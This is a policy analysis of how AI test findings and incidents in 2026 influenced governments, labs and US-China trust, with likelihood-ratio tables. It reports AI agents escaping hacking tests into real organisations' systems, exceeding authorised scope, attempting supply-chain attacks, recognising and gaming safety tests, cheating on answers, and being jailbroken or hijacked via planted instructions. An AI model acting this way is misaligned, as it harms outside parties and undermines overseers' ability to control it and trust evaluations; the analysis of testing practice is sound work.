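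Both results can be right. UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to design a situation in which a model was likely to misbehave, while the 34 flags amount to about one in every 1,600 tasks. The simulation that produced the flags is better evidence of how Astra behaves on a typical day. The British test is more informative about rare but severe failures, and it shows a worsening trend across three models.

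UK AISI published its report on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, so customers and other governments could not use it when deciding whether to accept the model. OpenAI could have learned of the results sooner, but there is no public evidence that it changed the release because of them.

The same day, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico writes that OpenAI suspended the launch because of the British finding. But Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's own tests, in which the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The British finding may have made OpenAI take this fault more seriously, but the only evidence for that is the timing and the similarity between the two models' faults.

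### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during its tests, because a faulty configuration had left a test environment connected to the internet. UK AISI reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened files that were not public.

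These incidents are stronger evidence than laboratory findings because they reached real systems, but some are stronger than others. The programmer Simon Willison points out that UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off their safeguards, which made the attacks "entirely unsurprising" to him. Someone who would have expected this behaviour whether or not AI poses a severe danger has no reason to change their estimate of that danger. Because the safeguards were off, the incident is also poor evidence about how well they work, but it is better evidence about what models tend to do without them, since nobody had told the agents to attack those targets.

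OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in by pausing some training for two weeks, and Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules. The break-in also affected how OpenAI tests its models. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI explains how one evaluation that tempts a model to misbehave relates to the incident. In the same update, six days after the card appeared, the company added that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable across settings.

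On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that UK AISI began building stricter network controls and a system to detect and block malicious agents as they act. By late October, UK AISI had also published an investigation into why Mythos 5 attempted a supply chain attack during the incident.

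OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September it said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. News agencies attributed the pause to different incidents. The Press Trust of India cited an agent that got past an internet filter during training on 20 September, and the Associated Press cited agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

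Officials used the incidents mainly to demand information from OpenAI and, in Washington and Beijing, to open talks on reporting such events.

The pauses are weaker evidence of a changed risk estimate than they appear. A company whose agents have broken into another company has to contain them, whatever it thinks about the chance of a catastrophe, and it also faces lawsuits and bad publicity. The pauses were also temporary. By its own account, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. It released the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The incidents changed OpenAI's safeguards and timing much more than its plans to build stronger models.

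### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was beginning to improve itself across the industry, and he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. By early December OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluator, writes Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi. In a second essay in November, Amodei called for laws on risk assessment, testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

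Embedded evaluators could see how a company uses its models before release, but they can narrow disagreement between the company and outsiders only if they can publish what they find. Liam Byrne, a British MP, told the prime minister on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The exchange does not include Anthropic's side, and some redactions may protect security. Even so, a reader who already distrusts Anthropic will not learn much from a report the company has edited.

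Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It followed a summer of incidents, which may have helped bring it about. But a president who thought the risk small could also have welcomed an agreement that required little of the government and made regulation seem less necessary. The accord is therefore weak evidence that the administration had come to think the risk was greater.

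### Britain's change of position

The clearest change in a government's stated view came from Britain. In January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". He said the world had reached a tipping point at which the technology could begin to cause significant harm.

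Burnham told MPs that his intervention "has come from the AI Security Institute" (AISI), the country's testing institute, as well as from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. He read aloud from AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated the previous day, which said that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". His response, announced in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, includes a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027.

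This is the strongest case in the record, on a scale of effects that runs from a finding being cited to a finding changing a decision. Burnham described the risk as higher than the government had in January, gave his reasons, and made a decision. He did not give a probability, and the institute said it remained "highly uncertain".

The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of other events that month. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, the day before the letter's date. A cyberattack he described as AI-enabled had just disrupted services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. He also said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The letter relied partly on evidence that companies were using AI to build their next models, which goes beyond the institute's own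 test results. Burnham had been prime minister only since July, so some of the change may reflect a new leader's priorities.

The NCSC's advice of 1 December is easier to trace to a test. Help Net Security reports that after two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy technology chief, wrote that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that the agency said risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

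Haigh also warned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The simulated network had no human defenders, and a fault in its router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The NCSC had helped review the network's security design and belongs to the same government as UK AISI, so it had little reason to distrust the result. A foreign government might have given the same test less weight.

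### Did incidents matter more than panels and joint tests?

The decisions of 2026 support the hypothesis that incidents and developers' own results had more influence than panels or joint tests. This is to be expected, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has to decide what to do about the model, often within days, while a panel report or joint exercise seldom requires a particular decision.

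However, tests and incidents overlap. The Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's three break-ins and UK AISI's incident all happened during tests. People responded much more to these tests going wrong and harming outsiders than to any score the tests were meant to produce.

Defenders of shared testing can reply that it made the incidents easier to understand and believe. *That Mythos moment*, an analysis by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that UK AISI had been running the same hacking tests since 2023 and so could compare Mythos with earlier models. Without such a series, nobody outside Anthropic could have said whether the company was exaggerating. UK AISI's study of Astra did something similar for the summer's incidents. A single break-in might be a fluke or the result of careless configuration, but repeating the situation with three models can show whether the tendency is growing.

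This is a good argument for a national institute with a long record and early access to models. It supports the joint exercises less, since nobody appears to have used their results to interpret the incidents. It also gives little support to the panels. The UN panel carefully explained the Hugging Face break-in in a brief, but published it a month after OpenAI had announced its first pause.

If testing makes incidents more credible, governments with strong testing institutes should have reacted more to the same incidents. Britain has a better-funded institute than the United States, and its stated view changed more. But the two governments differ in many other ways, including how much they stand to gain from American AI companies, so this comparison is only weak evidence that testing makes incidents more credible.

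Findings of danger have also changed the minds of some people who build AI. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with more than 15 years in the field writes that he had expected language models to become an ordinary, bounded technology but is now extremely concerned. He cites the models' progress and how well they recognise when people are watching them. He expects future experiments to reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human constraints.

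### Actors whose stated view did not change

Trump's public position on safeguards stayed the same through the summer. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, does not seem to have changed his views either, according to Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of his. When Huang testified before Congress around the start of December, he reportedly said he did not know or could not recall many things.

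Both men have strong reasons to play down the danger. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority, and Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train their models. What the two men say is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they think AI is. Trump's own administration restricted access to two American models in June, three months before he dismissed the need for guardrails.

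## Do rival states accept each other's test results?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly accepted the other's test results as a reason to change a risk estimate. Companies and researchers use the other country's results more freely, partly because anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models and repeat the tests.

### How distrust weakens a report of danger

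Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that one of its own country's models is dangerous, and a rival's institute then reports that it is. The government thinks the institute is honest with probability t, and that a dishonest institute would call the model dangerous whatever it found. As before, s is the chance that an honest test flags a dangerous model, and f is the chance that it wrongly flags a safe one. A dangerous model gets a bad report with probability ts + (1 − t), and a safe one with probability tf + (1 − t), so:

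likelihood ratio of a report of danger = (ts + 1 − t) ÷ (tf + 1 − t)

The table uses a good test, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

| Chance that the tester is honest (t) | Likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 12% |

The first doubts about a rival's honesty weaken its test reports the most. If a government sees a one in ten chance that a rival would flag a model as dangerous whatever the test found, the rival's warning raises the government's estimate of the danger by only a little over half as much as a fully trusted warning would. Honest tests seldom flag safe models, so even a small chance of such dishonesty accounts for most of the false alarms.

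Better testing does little to fix this. If t is 0.5, a perfect test would raise the estimate to 18 percent instead of 17. The rival government, which trusts its own institute, would go from 10 percent to 67 percent with the ordinary test. The two governments started with the same estimate, but after the report their estimates would differ by 50 percentage points.

An institute can also mislead by publishing only some of its accurate results. Suppose it runs ten independent tests of this quality and publishes only those that find danger. A dangerous model would almost certainly fail at least one test, but so would about 40 percent of safe models. A reader who knew about this selection would use a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and put the probability that the model is dangerous at 22 percent.

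### Admissions against interest

A tester's possible dishonesty weakens a report only if a dishonest tester would have wanted to make it. Someone who lies to protect their own side would never report danger in their own side's model, so only honest testers make such reports. Let t be the probability that the tester is honest, and let s and f be the probabilities that an honest tester reports danger when the model is dangerous and when it is safe. The probability of a danger report is then ts if the model is dangerous and tf if it is safe. The t cancels out of the ratio between them, which stays at 18 even for a reader who thinks the tester is probably dishonest.

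The same reasoning applies to a tester who clears a rival's model. The next table shows all four cases for a reader who gives the tester a 50% chance of being honest.

| What the tester reports | Likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's model is dangerous | 1.8 | 17% |
| Its own side's model is dangerous | 18 | 67% |
| The rival's model is safe | 0.11 | 1% |
| Its own side's model is safe | 0.56 | 6% |

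It is often unclear which AI test reports go against the tester's interest, because the hacking ability that makes a model dangerous also makes it a more impressive product. If a dishonest developer would exaggerate its model's danger half the time for publicity, the ratio in the second row falls from 18 to about 2.5, and the estimate rises only to 22 percent.

National pride also complicates official tests. An American institute that wanted to make a Chinese model look threatening would have to say that China was catching up, while one that wanted to show America was ahead would have to say that American models were better at hacking. These temptations partly offset each other, which makes American scores for hacking ability somewhat more believable than the formula suggests.

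### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's political mandate gives Chinese readers a reason to doubt it, though the mandate doesn't show that its measurements are wrong. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and its tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI. NIST says CAISI will also continue to advocate for American interests within the Network.

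The assessments CAISI has published since September 2025 include these:

| Model and date of publication | Main American comparisons | Finding on ability | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost all of 19 benchmarks | Security, political narratives, cost, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind the American leaders | Censorship, adoption |
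| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind | Cost |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to a model released six months earlier | Security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | The models most capable at hacking | Far behind at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 | Safeguards |

CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation mixed science with trade promotion. When CAISI published the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) reported the "adversary AI" label along with the findings.

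Some of those findings concerned real dangers. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Under a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

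Other findings had little to do with severe harm. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, that one American model cost 35 percent less to use for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. A Chinese official who wanted to accept the jailbreak result would have had to separate it from the report's criticism of his government and promotion of American competitors.

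CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model went along with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. CAISI called it a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking, though CAISI's own scores are more mixed. Kimi did no better than V3.1 on one hacking benchmark, but scored 50.5 percent to V3.1's 36.7 on another. It also beat GPT-5 on one set of maths problems.

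The 2026 assessments in the table leave out political censorship and report several results that favor the Chinese developers. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). An American institute had no reason to invent these results, so even a suspicious reader should trust them almost fully.

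To test GLM-5.2 fairly, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings, including a prompt for maths questions without which scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. Its comparison of safeguards was less even. It tested the American models with their developers' extra filters and the Chinese models without any, because people who run a downloaded model usually have none. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal could use, but weak evidence of which company trained its model more carefully.

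### Eight months or 3 percent

CAISI's claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind rests on a statistical method borrowed from school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The method assumes that the model solves the task with this probability:

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving five subjects equal weight. It then looked for the date when American models had reached DeepSeek's level.

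By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old. The disagreement is mainly about which benchmarks to use. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro averaged about 96 percent on three sets of maths problems and GPT-5.5 averaged about 98. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer who reported only the maths results could truthfully say the two models were almost equal.

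*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. This figure does not contradict CAISI's, though the public in each country hears the one that suits its government. When most models do well on most questions, a small difference in average scores can represent many months of progress.

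CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which would rule out the selective publishing described above, but foreign readers have to take its word for this. Two of the benchmarks, including the software-rewriting test on which DeepSeek did so badly, were also closed to the public. This prevents developers from training a model on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

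### The British study

UK AISI reached similar conclusions about hacking in language that a Chinese reader would find easier to accept. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the institute in July 2026, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

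On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. V4 Pro did worse than a model of similar age that was not among the best at hacking even at release. UK AISI considers these longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Through most of 2025 it measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the Chinese models seem to have been catching up.

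The study does not cover politics or which country is winning. It describes the benefits of open-weight models, such as privacy and easier research, before the danger that criminals can remove the models' safeguards. It also reports that the Chinese models were much cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the American models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

CAISI and UK AISI both found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Their agreement gives a neutral reader some reason to trust the result, but it may not persuade a Chinese official, because Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together.

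UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 that same month. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, compared with step 28.5 for the American models most capable at hacking. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never ran code of its own choosing on a target, while the American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives overall scores on those tasks of 32 percent for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models.

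These figures can also be read as a warning about American AI. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but the American models could do far more damage if someone got around theirs. The institutes measured this with the American models' outer safeguards switched off. China could cite the results as official American evidence that the most dangerous hacking models are American, which would be more convincing than a Chinese test with the same finding.

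### Z.ai's warning about its own model

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would withhold the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users, and they note a similarity to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. They quote a commentator who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons.

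This is the nearest thing in the record to a Chinese admission against interest, though Z.ai also stood to gain from it. The company had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January and planned another listing in Shanghai, so it had investors to impress, and a two-week delay was an easy way to sound responsible. At least one American competitor took the claim seriously. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an industry newsletter article, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within three days by warning about open-weight models that are this good at hacking.

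After Z.ai released the weights, several outsiders checked the claim:

- On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.
- On 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published Anthropic's tests, which also found strong hacking skills.
- On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.
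- The security company Irregular recorded successful multistage attacks, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. As the title suggests, some of the model's correct answers came from cheating.
- On an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it where closed models had been 6 to 7 months before.

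Anthropic's results need the most care because it competes with Z.ai. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The comparison helped Anthropic argue for tighter limits on open-weight models, but the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate how closely a cheaper rival matched its own model at this task.

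Z.ai and Anthropic disagree about the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai said it would strengthen them before release. Anthropic got past them in 64 to 100 percent of its simulated tests using simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against its own protected models. Both companies' claims favour their own products, but because GLM-5.3's weights are public, a laboratory in a third country could settle much of the disagreement by repeating the attacks.

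### How China has responded

There is no clear official Chinese reply on record to CAISI's evaluations, but that doesn't show that China rejects them. A ministry may ignore a foreign report because it considers the report propaganda, or because its experts find it useful and would rather not say so.

In one unofficial reaction to an American study of Chinese AI, Chinese editors distrusted its warnings about China but accepted its account of Chinese success. The magazine Wenhua Zongheng translated the study, by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, in September 2026, and Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, republished it. The editors told readers that the threats in the study were ultimately a means of lobbying for the suppression of China and did not represent objective facts. Yet the headline presented the study as a rare admission by American hawks that they were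 losing ground.

This is what the formula predicts for a reader with a low t. An American hawk would claim that Chinese AI is dangerous whether or not it is, but is less likely to invent Chinese success. But the think tank could have had a motive to invent that too, since new restrictions are easier to justify when a rival is catching up.

Chinese officials have adopted some of the concerns that Western testers raise, without crediting the testers. In September 2026, a standards committee supervised by China's internet regulator published a new version of the country's AI safety governance framework. According to Arab48 (2026), it warns that models may take permissions nobody gave them, deceive their evaluators and hide their abilities. The committee may have drawn these concerns from foreign research, Chinese research or the summer's incidents.

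*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its situation was probably fictional. American and Chinese testers therefore seem to face the same problem.

Chinese developers publish few safety results that rival states could treat as admissions. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6 percent. Only nine of those results were available by the time the model was released. The companies may have run tests they did not publish, according to Arab48, which relays a Reuters account of the study.

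CAISI pointed out in July that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 without publishing its own results for hacking, agent security or safeguards. In August, Z.ai published two hacking scores for GLM-5.3. CAISI's criticism may have contributed to this decision, though the company also had better scores to show. Z.ai had not answered an earlier American suggestion, reported in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), that it might have built GLM-5.2 by illegally training on the outputs of American models.

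### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese institutions have also tested American models for severe risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covered seven kinds of risk from American and Chinese models, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", the points at which it thinks development or deployment should stop. Most crossed an early-warning "yellow line" for persuading and manipulating people.

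Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that worked with the laboratory on the underlying framework, also runs a public platform that compares the risks of models from both countries. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of institutions that represents China in dealings with foreign safety institutes, does not appear to have published tests of American models in its own name.

No US government body appears to have used any of this work. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 lists only its own tests and Z.ai's published results as sources. American officials may have read the Chinese tests privately, and may have thought them unnecessary, since CAISI has much better access to American models than any Chinese laboratory does.

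Washington should still have given the Shanghai results some weight. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to discredit American AI could have announced that American models had crossed a red line, but this one didn't. By the earlier reasoning, its failure to find such a danger counts as much as the same result from a trusted tester. However, Chinese testers generally have to use American models through public services, with the safeguards on and no access to the models' internals, so they are less likely to find a hidden danger, whatever their motives. The results also cover models from mid-2025, which are long out of date.

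### What each side can check for itself

A government that distrusts a foreign report can ask its own scientists to repeat the test. If they get the same result, the foreign tester's honesty no longer matters, and in the earlier example the government's estimate rises from 10 percent to 67 percent after all. Its officials also don't have to say they accepted anything from a rival.

CAISI, an American government body, already uses Chinese developers' published test results as scientific evidence, although no American official has described this as trust. It downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, ran the model on its own servers and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests. The scores matched, which showed that CAISI had set the model up correctly. It did the same with one of DeepSeek's scores for V4 Pro.

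Chinese laboratories could check some of CAISI's claims in return, but not all of them:

| CAISI's claim | Could a Chinese laboratory repeat the test? |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 scores 21.4 percent at building exploits | Yes, because the model and the benchmark are both public |
| GLM-5.2 scores 41.7 percent at rewriting software | No, because CAISI keeps the test private |
| GLM-5.2 resists publicly known hijacking attacks | Partly, because the attacks are public but the test environment is not |
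| Kimi K2 Thinking repeats party talking points in Chinese | Only if it agrees with CAISI about what counts as a talking point |

The Kimi K3 assessment, published 15 days after the GLM-5.2 report, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on the same exploit benchmark, which differs from the score in the first row. Neither document explains the difference. If a Chinese laboratory got a third figure, it would not be able to tell whether CAISI had been unfair or had only changed a setting.

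It is also much easier for Americans to repeat tests on Chinese models than the other way around. Americans can download China's leading models, but the strongest American ones are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in mainland China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concedes that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open, but it scored 42.2 percent on one of CAISI's hacking benchmarks, compared with 65.6 percent for GPT-5, so a Chinese laboratory that tested it would learn little about the models that worry people most.

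### When a result is accepted and changes little

American politicians have readily accepted American tests that make Chinese models look dangerous. In a November 2026 report, the two House committees relied on NIST's finding about GLM-5.3 and on an American developer's claim that the model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. They concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cyber security. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag is equally consistent with the public evidence and would have supported a calmer conclusion.

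Reassuring results have less effect. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington kept saying that China was catching up or might win. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks they say this because they are anxious about losing a race, and that better measurements will not relieve that anxiety. Nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

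Her explanation is plausible but incomplete. UK AISI measured a shrinking gap in hacking ability, so people who said that China was catching up had some evidence, at least in that area. A lead of a few months may also be too small to be reassuring, even if everyone agrees on its size.

The House committees also write that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, which makes it harder for any future test to reassure them. They may well be right, but the concern applies equally to American models.

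## How does disagreement over framing weaken the reports?

A government might ignore a finding it can't refute for reasons other than distrust. Officials may accept the finding but think other harms matter more, or treat it as a question of national security or trade. They may also doubt that AI deserves more concern than earlier technologies did. More testing could ease that doubt but would do little to change the other views.

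### Catastrophe, present harms and exclusion

Many developing countries worry less about AI being too powerful than about not having it. In a speech on the United Nations website, Secretary-General Guterres warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" and said most developing nations were being left out. Measures to prevent catastrophe can make this problem worse. Limits on open-weight models, for example, would make it harder for criminals to get dangerous AI, but they would also limit poor countries' access to useful AI that they can run themselves.

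A government in this position can raise its risk estimate a great deal without changing its policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 60 percent chance of losing $20 billion by falling behind in AI, and that spending $1 billion on computers and training would halve that chance. That spending would avert $6 billion in expected losses. The country also sees a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost it $100 billion. But it builds no advanced models, so spending $1 billion on safety would cut that chance by only a hundredth, which is worth $20 million. If a panel convinced the government that the chance of catastrophe was 30 percent, the safety spending would still be worth only $300 million.

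People who worry most about present harms, such as biased algorithms, have a different complaint, because the International AI Safety Report has offered them less since its 2026 edition narrowed its scope. The UN panel covers a much wider range of subjects, so it has little room for loss of control. Either choice gives some readers a reason to think the report isn't about their problem.

### New names for old institutes

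Since early 2025, governments have dropped the word "safety" from the names of two national institutes and the Network. The United States has also tried to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

| Date | Old name | New name | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | To reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications |
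| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | To support American innovation while keeping AI systems secure |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | To reflect changing priorities and the pace of AI development |
| September 2026 | "Artificial intelligence" in US government documents | "Super intelligence" | To capture the technology's promise and growing capabilities |

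Britain renamed its institute three days after the Paris summit ended. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and rules out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections from specialists, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. They had some reason to doubt Kyle, because Rishi Sunak had said as prime minister that the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent.

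Official interest in catastrophic risk continued after the name change. Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report warns of risks from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain "cannot afford to ignore" these risks. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee that day, Kyle (2025) repeated the warning and wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months.

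Kyle's statement is better evidence that the Report influenced Britain than the general welcome a minister gave the 2026 edition, because Kyle restated a specific warning and used it to explain an institute's work. Kyle had just taken "safety" out of the institute's name when he made the statement.

The American change went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it on 3 June 2025, complaining that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The department told CAISI to assess the state of international AI competition, guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of AI standards. It also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

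In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group, MacKenzie called this a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The list of weapons risks supports his view, but the word "demonstrable" may exclude risks such as loss of control, the severe harm that is hardest to demonstrate before it happens. The department's examples omit loss of control, though the department did ask CAISI to look for covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems.

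The trend extends beyond these two countries. In the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, an international panel found that governments increasingly frame AI governance as a national security issue and agree little on its direction (summarised in Smith, 2026).

A government that sees AI this way can treat a finding of danger as a reason to develop the technology. If a model can break into well-defended networks, a safety regulator may want to delay it, while a defence ministry may want to have it before a rival does. The US executive order of June 2026 reflects both concerns. It set up a process for identifying and reviewing the most capable models, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences and keep the United States ahead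 in AI. A report that persuades two rival governments that AI is more dangerous could therefore lead both to build it faster.

### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

The AI summits lost the word "safety" too, and the governments attending them wrote less and less about severe harm.

| Summit | Did the US, UK and China all support the text? | What the text contains on danger |
|---|---|---|
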